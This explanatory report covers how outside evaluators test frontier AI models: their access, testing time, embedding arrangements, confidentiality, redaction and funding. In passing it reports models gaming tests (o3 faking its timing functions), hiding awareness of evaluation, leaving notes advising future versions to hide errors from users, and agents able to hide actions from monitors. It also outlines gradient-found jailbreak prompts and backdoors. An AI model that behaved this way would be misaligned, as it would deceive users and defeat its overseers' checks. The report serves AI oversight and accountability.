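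The company can also show testers the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a harmful answer is three words long, and the model assigns those words probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, each calculated after the words before it. The chance of the whole answer is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000. Testers can calculate this from a single reading of the probabilities. Without them, they would have to collect about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful one at least once. However, the calculation covers only one exact wording, and the same harmful content can be worded in many ways. Sharing the probabilities also puts trade secrets at risk, since researchers have shown that they can reveal details of a model's size and design.

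With still deeper access, testers can examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can train a simple detector on activations from situations the model clearly treats as tests, then look for the same pattern elsewhere. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the model's written reasoning. A newer Anthropic tool, which turns activations into sentences, found signs of it 16% of the time. The methods differ, so neither figure is a settled rate, but both suggest that much evaluation awareness doesn't appear in written reasoning.

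When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo argues that outside evaluators should get whatever access a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. Access to a model's internals is the riskiest kind for companies, because someone with enough of it could reconstruct parts of the model or even steal the weights.

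Intermediate checkpoints can show when a fault first appeared, but it usually takes training data and logs to find out why. For example, staff may have rewarded a coding agent for claiming success whether or not it had succeeded. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. A tester who saw only the finished model might never have learned where that behavior began. But training data is also one of a company's most valuable secrets, and in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that seemed to have given evaluators more than an outline of it.

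Documents and conversations with staff help outsiders judge the company as well as the model. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. An engineer might mention in an interview that the coding agent had deleted files before and that the team had attributed it to chance. Such access takes a lot of staff time, and evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally pass information from one to another.

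Some companies provide a simpler kind of information, a formal statement about their own results. For example, OpenAI has told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. Such a statement is very easy for the company to provide, but METR has to trust that it is accurate.

Charnock and colleagues warn against treating one kind of access as a substitute for another. An evaluator who had read every document about a model could still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) if they could only look for it by sending the model requests.

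### Whether sending requests is enough

As far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside auditors of leading companies' models mostly sent the models requests and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors who work this way can prove that a failure exists but have great difficulty showing that one doesn't. They can't try every possible request, or even close to it, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows roughly what they will ask can also train the model to answer those questions well without fixing the underlying fault.

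With access to the model's internals, auditors can calculate which small change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, make that change and repeat the calculation. The result is often a string of apparent gibberish that no human red-teamer would think to type. Auditors can also alter the model's activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger through text.

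Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. By sending requests, the auditor can only collect more conversations in which it doesn't. It would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander if no detector could identify from its activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. In practice this test may often be inconclusive, because a capable model will probably register a user's politics if the user mentions them, and it can do so without pandering. A detector may also fail because it is a poor one, and Casper and colleagues describe these tools as imperfect.

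*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a stronger case for testing a model by sending it requests than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper might lead readers to expect. It argues that every audit should include at least this access, because the answers come from the actual system and auditors can use the same methods whatever the model's design. Sending requests also carries less risk for the company. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so the two papers disagree more about how often the minimum is enough than about the minimum itself.

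While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Customers cannot edit the activations of a model that runs on the company's servers, so not every failure found by attacking a model's internals should be treated as a danger to the public. But someone who stole the weights could carry out the same attack. Researchers have also found gibberish prompts by working on openly published models, then used them successfully on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Outside testers can use this method when they have no access to a model's internals, but so can attackers.

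Since 2024, evaluation awareness has strengthened the case for deeper access. A system's responses to an auditor show how it behaves in practice only if it behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested, which o3 did not. Apollo now thinks evaluators should assume that this awareness is always present and always affects the results. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, and three of the 2024 paper's authors worked there, but the o3 experiment is still good evidence.

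How much access evaluators need depends largely on the claim being tested. If a model with reduced safeguards writes a working exploit, that shows it can, and evaluators don't need its activations to confirm it. Supporting a claim that a model would never sabotage its developer takes far more evidence than a set of good answers.

Casper and colleagues think companies can manage the security risks of deeper access. Evaluators can use an API to run their analysis on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights. They can also develop their methods on a mock model before the company runs them on the real one, or work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements, which financial auditors already sign, give the company a legal remedy if something leaks. Casper and colleagues also point out that AI companies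 regularly hire researchers from each other, and that those researchers may take more secrets with them than an auditor would.

Charnock and colleagues believe that companies could already offer fine-tuning, word probabilities and detailed accounts of their own tests without a significant security risk. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access to the internals of a closed model. Ten months after their paper, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

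### How long testers get

The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* reports that METR had access to o3 for three weeks before OpenAI released it in April 2025. In that time, METR caught the model cheating in roughly 1% to 2% of test cases. In one case, o3 replaced the functions that timed its program so that the program appeared to run extremely fast.

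Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. They can still run their existing tests and find obvious problems. Three weeks was more than evaluators typically got in 2025.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Apollo and AISI on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Less than a week |
| METR on o3, 2025 | Three weeks |
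| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 10 business days |
| The EU code's example for most tests | At least 20 business days |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | 11 weeks |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Four months |

The two longest periods are for investigations not tied to a particular launch. The pre-launch tests are too few to show a trend, but METR had less time with Opus 5.5 in 2026 than with o3.

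More computers can shorten the testing, but someone still has to read the transcripts. Suppose three people each spend six hours a day reading, and each transcript takes half an hour. In 10 working days they can read 360. If they need the first five days to build a new test, they can read only 180, and if they find no failures, the 3/n rule means the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. With 20 days, they would have 15 left after building the test, enough to read 540 transcripts and lower that limit to about 0.6%. Doubling the time triples the number of transcripts they can read because they build the test only once.

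Longer tests take more of the company's staff time to supervise, and a fixed testing period before each launch may delay the release. Better access can partly make up for a shorter test. Testers who can see the model's word probabilities need fewer runs, and those who get a good description of the company's own tests don't have to repeat them. But a tester with only four days will get little use out of a thousand pages of internal documents.

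It also matters when the company receives the findings. METR's Lucas Sato said that METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025. OpenAI released the model six days later. That may have been enough time to adjust a filter, but not for much retraining.

### When the released model is not the one tested

Companies can give testers more time by letting them start on an early checkpoint, but training continues while they work. Apollo's alarming results for Claude Opus 4, for example, no longer applied to the model that Anthropic released. A model can also become riskier after the testers have finished, because more reinforcement learning may make an agent better at hacking or teach it to hide its shortcuts.

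Either way, readers can no longer apply the results directly to the product. They have to rely on the company's account of what changed and whether it matters, and outside testers can't check that account without access to the newer version. Adding tools or rewriting the system prompt can also change how a model behaves, even if its weights stay the same.

Early tests give staff time to fix faults, so it makes sense to give testers an early version and then the release candidate. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had done this with o3. METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

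The second round can be shorter than the first, but it needs enough runs to detect a change. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of 200 runs at the early checkpoint and in 5% of 200 runs after a fix. The difference has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the five-point drop is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level and could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 10% to 5%, testers would need about 430 runs on each version. They won't be able to complete that many the day before launch unless each run is quick.

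Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to the model version they tested, even after the company replaces it. Other researchers could then repeat the test, and the company would find it harder to publish only its most favorable test runs.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators stay for weeks or months, so they don't have to fit all their questions into the days before a launch. They can also trace a problem in a finished model back to the training run that produced it.

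METR tried some of the necessary arrangements in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it assessed between February 16 and March 16, 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential facts from that report METR could use in public. METR then wrote the *Frontier Risk Report* and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. The companies had no right to approve it, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on its earlier agreements.

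The terms were otherwise favourable to the companies. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved METR's use of its information. If a fifth company had withdrawn after seeing a bad private report, readers would still have seen only four names. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered both hard to defend and of little relevance. METR said it needed good relations with the companies and acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

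In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

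The letter's signatories wanted evaluators to be independent of the companies and to have the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks. That access would cover offices, data, tools and candid private conversations with staff, but not sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They also asked each company to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. They wanted evaluators to be able to go directly to the board and publish their findings, without companies suing them or cutting off their funding over an unwelcome result. Oddly, the letter doesn't set a minimum length for an evaluation, even though too little time can make good access useless.

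#### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, after difficult negotiations over publication, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but withholding architecture details could matter for safety. A new design might let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, and METR would want to know that before relying on the written reasoning.

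METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Reuters reports that SecureBio is working at this level on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval.

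Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's arrangement doesn't include that freedom. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

Anthropic compares the programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He said that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six researchers with employee-level access also have as many documents to deal with as an employee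 does. His firm sells security services, but his point about numbers is sound. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners answer to a regulator, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

#### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, and gave each of them a more specific job than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. It divides this into four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

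- To check that training didn't encourage such behaviour, Apollo will get training data and records of which actions earned rewards.
- To check that demanding tests don't provoke it, Apollo can send its own requests to models and checkpoints.
- To check that models haven't tried it during internal use, Apollo will examine behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring has flagged.
- To check that the model's reasoning would give it away, Apollo needs the raw reasoning and information about the monitors that read it.

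A conventional test before release would mostly address the second claim. The other three depend on records that OpenAI has rarely shown to outsiders.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, subject to agreed limits on access and resources. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the models' internals during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. thezvi thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

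The table compares these arrangements with the conditions in the open letter. A dash means that the term has not been reported.

| Arrangement | Systems and records | Contact with company staff | Duration | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest level (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow review | – | One review | Needs approval | – |
| Anthropic, middle level | More information | – | – | No approval needed | Allowed, but evaluators can dispute it publicly |
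| Anthropic, highest level (METR, six people) | Similar to internal risk teams, without customer data, privileged legal material or architecture | Staff may share information as with a colleague | – | No veto | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can dispute it publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo (six people) | Code, data, training records and checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods | Approved staff | Four months | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |
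| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | – | First phase covers one run | After redaction | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Alignment tests used after training | – | – | After redaction | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | – | Some findings, as work proceeds | Confidential information |
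| AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | Same as highly privileged employees, without sensitive third-party data | Candid private conversations | None set | Findings, evidence, methods and terms | Time-limited, to protect trade secrets, customers, privacy, security and public safety |

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Apollo may not publish what it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

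#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Several safety researchers objected that these terms fell well short of what Altman had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a problem that never reached a formal report.

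Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, until OpenAI fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. thezvi welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen good evaluators, but noticed that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise.

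OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for the safety claims under review.

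Ahmad's defence is reasonable for an investigation with a fixed question. Apollo doesn't need every Slack message to check whether a training run rewarded deception, and it will see records that few outsiders have seen. But the critics are right about the promise, because an employee can join a conversation about a problem nobody assigned to them, which Apollo's staff can't do. OpenAI could fix much of this without exposing more of its code by letting any employee speak to the evaluators in private.

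The evaluators accepted these terms although they had asked for more. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter in a personal capacity two months earlier. An organisation that refuses anything below its minimum may get no access, but accepting less makes it easier for the next company to offer the same. Apollo called its agreement an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

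## Confidentiality, publication rights and independence

Evaluators usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement before they can see an unreleased model. The company needs some protection, because evaluators will learn things that a rival or an attacker would like to know. But the same agreement may let the company keep bad results from the public, and readers of the finished report often can't tell whether information was left out to protect them or only to protect the company.

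### What the secrecy protects

Trade secrets cause the most argument. A company doesn't want rivals to learn how it designed a model, what data it used or how much computing power the training took. This secrecy mainly serves the company, although the public also gains if it slows down a careless rival or a hostile state. But someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that an evaluator may need the same information to judge a model's risk.

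METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) relied partly on confidential information. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own because its training and abilities were so similar to those of Opus 4.5. It told METR privately how the scale and training had changed. Partly because of this, METR thought the changes might be too large for the older model's good behaviour to offer strong reassurance about the new one. METR called the disagreement minor and agreed that the overall risk was very low, but the public can't judge who was right about the similarity without the figures.

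Secrecy about launch plans also helps the company, since rivals who know the date can prepare for it. The secrecy does little harm if evaluators can publish on the day of the launch, but it still keeps their findings from the public during the weeks when an outcry might change the company's decision.

Keeping customer data secret serves customers, few of whom would want evaluators to read their conversations. But those conversations are also some of the best evidence of how a model behaves in real use. A company can partly resolve this conflict by removing names, or by giving evaluators a sample from users who have agreed to share their conversations.

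Companies and outside testers both have an interest in keeping security details secret. A description of a flaw in a company's monitoring would help thieves and embarrass the company, and a future AI model might learn from it how to avoid detection. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Once an outsider has confirmed a repair, the company has much less reason to withhold the details.

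Secrecy about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, mostly serves the public. An evaluator can usually report that a model helped with eight of ten steps and leave the steps unnamed. Other biologists then can't tell whether those eight were the hard ones, so a second qualified reviewer should see the full record.

METR judges a company's redactions fairly carefully. It considers what the company removed, whether METR agrees with the stated reason, whether the redaction fairly balances the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text matters to any disagreement between METR and the company. Anthropic had removed five passages from its report on Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing any of them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more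 about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

That check covered only text that Anthropic had written and then removed. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR in private, some of which was relevant. For instance, Anthropic said it had found methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about uncaught mistakes in other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that a scan for bad incentives in its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. Both facts are public because METR was free to mention them.

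### What evaluators agree to

A non-disclosure agreement lets a company share secrets with an evaluator, who promises not to pass them on. Excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 from several of its agreements define confidential information to include what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's technology and business, the evaluator's own work, and the terms of the agreement. Findings are therefore confidential by default, and the evaluator needs an exception or permission to publish them. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

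The excerpts also require written approval before publication. OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would look for confidential material and leave the conclusions about risk alone. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Evaluators know about such a right while they are writing, even if the company never uses it.

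One of the clauses treats a model as "non-public" until OpenAI releases it, and applies separately to each version and snapshot, so an evaluator that tested an early checkpoint could still need permission to publish after the launch. If OpenAI cancelled the model, the evaluator might never be free to publish, even if OpenAI had considered the model too risky to sell and the public had good reason to want to know what was wrong with it.

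A right of redaction is narrower, since the company can remove particular passages but the rest doesn't need its approval. After METR published its GPT-5 report in 2025, Sato listed what had been removed: details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He said that none of the removals affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report not intended as formal oversight.

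The checklist is probably the most important item. It contained questions for OpenAI about things METR could not test itself. For instance, only the developer has the training records that would show whether a model had learned to hide an ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

Small differences in wording matter in assurances of this kind. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers. In one answer, OpenAI said there had been no "direct" training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, which leaves open whether there was indirect pressure. On the assumptions behind its six-month forecast of the models' abilities, METR reported only that OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR had not verified any of the statements, so readers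 have to rely on both OpenAI's word and METR's interpretation of it.

A company can also restrict whether evaluators may tell readers that something is missing. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring exercise, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not disclose the redactions independently, as they had been able to do in some earlier evaluations. The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal:

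| METR's work | What the company could keep out | What METR could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Any conclusion that depended on non-public information | METR described OpenAI's legal rights in a note |
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Non-public information | METR and Redwood described how OpenAI's comments had affected the report |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | METR could not disclose the redactions independently |
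| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Narrow categories set in advance | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified |

If evaluators can't mention redactions, readers can't tell whether a problem is missing from a report because nobody found it or because the company removed it. Admitting that something is missing usually does a company little harm, though it can occasionally reveal a secret. METR warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they do have access to.

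According to Reuters, companies have also discussed having their employees watch embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. The ban makes sense for individuals, who can't forget what they have read. It would be much more damaging if it applied to whole organisations, because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations, and one that has seen several companies' models can recognise when a model is unusual. An organisation with a single client would also find it harder to criticise that client. METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies evidently haven't imposed such a ban on METR as a whole.

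The terms for withdrawal determine what the public learns if an evaluation ends early. METR's pilot let companies leave without public notice. This made it easier for them to agree to take part, but it was most useful to a company facing a bad report. An evaluator may also want to withdraw, for example because it isn't getting the access it was promised, and if its contract terms are confidential, it may be unable to explain why. Publicly announcing each evaluation at the start would solve much of this problem, because readers would notice if no report appeared.

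### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to their rivals. By October 8, according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had advanced. A week later it announced its agreement with METR, which includes no right to veto publication.

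Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

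Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have had an interest in how the negotiations looked. But Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its statement a year earlier that it reviews and approves assessors' publications, unless it has changed its practice or treats embedded evaluators differently. The monitoring exercise was also an exception to the practice OpenAI described, because METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

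Requiring new evaluators to get approval before publishing can help, because they may not recognise which details are sensitive. But they may also be the most willing to publish awkward findings. Anthropic could set a date when the approval period ends, so that evaluators don't have to be agreeable to gain the right to publish freely.

According to Infobae, Anthropic says it shows some evidence to evaluators instead of publishing it, because the evidence is commercially sensitive or would be useful to malicious people. The company lets the evaluators publish their reasoning and conclusions. This can work well if they can also say when the missing evidence weakens a conclusion.

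### Preventing leaks

Companies fear leaks, so METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on a model know which company made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows the real name. They keep separate, secret copies of the software for each evaluation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns them about meeting titles on room displays, thin walls, and betting on public forecasting sites about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

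Some of these rules cover METR staff's public comments as well as leaks. Staff may compare two models on a specific published test, but outside official communications METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. Their comments about AI companies must rest on public information. This is a sensible precaution, since a confident remark from someone with private access can reveal what they have seen. It also requires some of the best-informed people outside the companies to be unusually careful in public debate.

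Good rules don't remove the risk of theft. METR (2026) described its two security incidents that year as near-misses. In the second, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In October 2026, the company and the researchers gave conflicting accounts of why. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher.

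Early reports mentioned information shared with an outside safety organisation, which some readers took to be METR. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named a person, Ryan Greenblatt. He was then chief scientist at Redwood, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. He has since joined METR. Korbak was OpenAI's contact for the investigation and had a legitimate reason to talk to Greenblatt.

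On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had sent disappearing messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

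Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said that an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It later added that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

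All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. They say OpenAI never explained in writing what they were accused of mishandling. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping AI reasoning readable, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year before. She admits opening a sensitive message by mistake but says she reported it at once. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

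Both sides agree that some of the researchers used Signal. OpenAI has not published evidence that any secret left the company, and nobody has shown publicly who spoke to The Information. The researchers have not proved that OpenAI fired them for their views, although all three had recently criticised the company or the pace of AI development. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secret it wants to protect. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI could have good legal and practical reasons for its silence, but thinks the dismissals will discourage others from speaking up whatever the truth is.

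Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He isn't a neutral witness, but the dismissals very likely had this effect, since employees can't tell which conversations are allowed. Embedded evaluators depend on employees volunteering information that the evaluators didn't know to ask for. In a letter to OpenAI's board, the three asked the company for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and an OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Written rules would also protect OpenAI's secrets, because the company could show that an employee had broken the rules. Whistleblower laws may protect an employee who reports a serious danger, but they are a poor substitute for rules about ordinary conversations.

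### Who chooses and who pays

An evaluator's source of funding can also be secret. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematical problems created by more than 60 mathematicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had helped pay for the test, but Epoch had agreed not to reveal this until OpenAI announced its o3 model. On December 20, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, whereas no earlier model had solved more than 2%. That day, Epoch thanked OpenAI in a footnote to its paper.

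OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and their solutions. It had promised not to train its models on them, but only verbally. A post on the forum LessWrong claimed that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. When the matter drew wider attention in January 2025, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, especially with the mathematicians. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

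None of this is evidence that OpenAI cheated. But readers who saw the score in December had little chance to take the funding and the access into account, and mathematicians who didn't want to work for OpenAI had no chance to refuse. Hiding who paid for a test has no obvious public benefit. OpenAI might have wanted to hide its work on advanced mathematics, but that was a commercial reason, and a weak one for not telling the authors.

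Openly paid work can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. Accenture owns Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and also promotes Anthropic's products to companies. NPR found that neither Accenture's nor Anthropic's press release mentioned the possible conflict.

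METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has acknowledged that this encourages it to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed those of the people they assess. He is surely right. Disclosure and a rule against assessing a close friend's or partner's work seem more realistic than excluding everyone with a connection, which would leave few competent evaluators.

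Companies usually choose their own evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the evaluator's team. (The magazine disclosed that its publisher is suing OpenAI.) A company needs to be able to reject someone who is a security risk, but it should have to give a reason.

A company's choice of evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would score a model's risk from 0 to 100, and their scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company could predict from their earlier work who would be most lenient and hired that person, the score would be about 12 points too low on average.

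The investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides unusually direct evidence that concern about future access can affect what evaluators publish. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly because they worried that a harsh experience would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Their concern was about access for everyone, including other evaluators, so a well-funded organisation would feel the same pressure.

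The report was still damaging to OpenAI, and METR has published other findings that companies must have disliked. It is hard to measure how much candour is lost, because there are few comparable reports by evaluators with no obligations to the company. METR lists 22 risk assessments, of which only three had no company involvement. Those three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose published weights METR could test without permission.

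### Possible remedies

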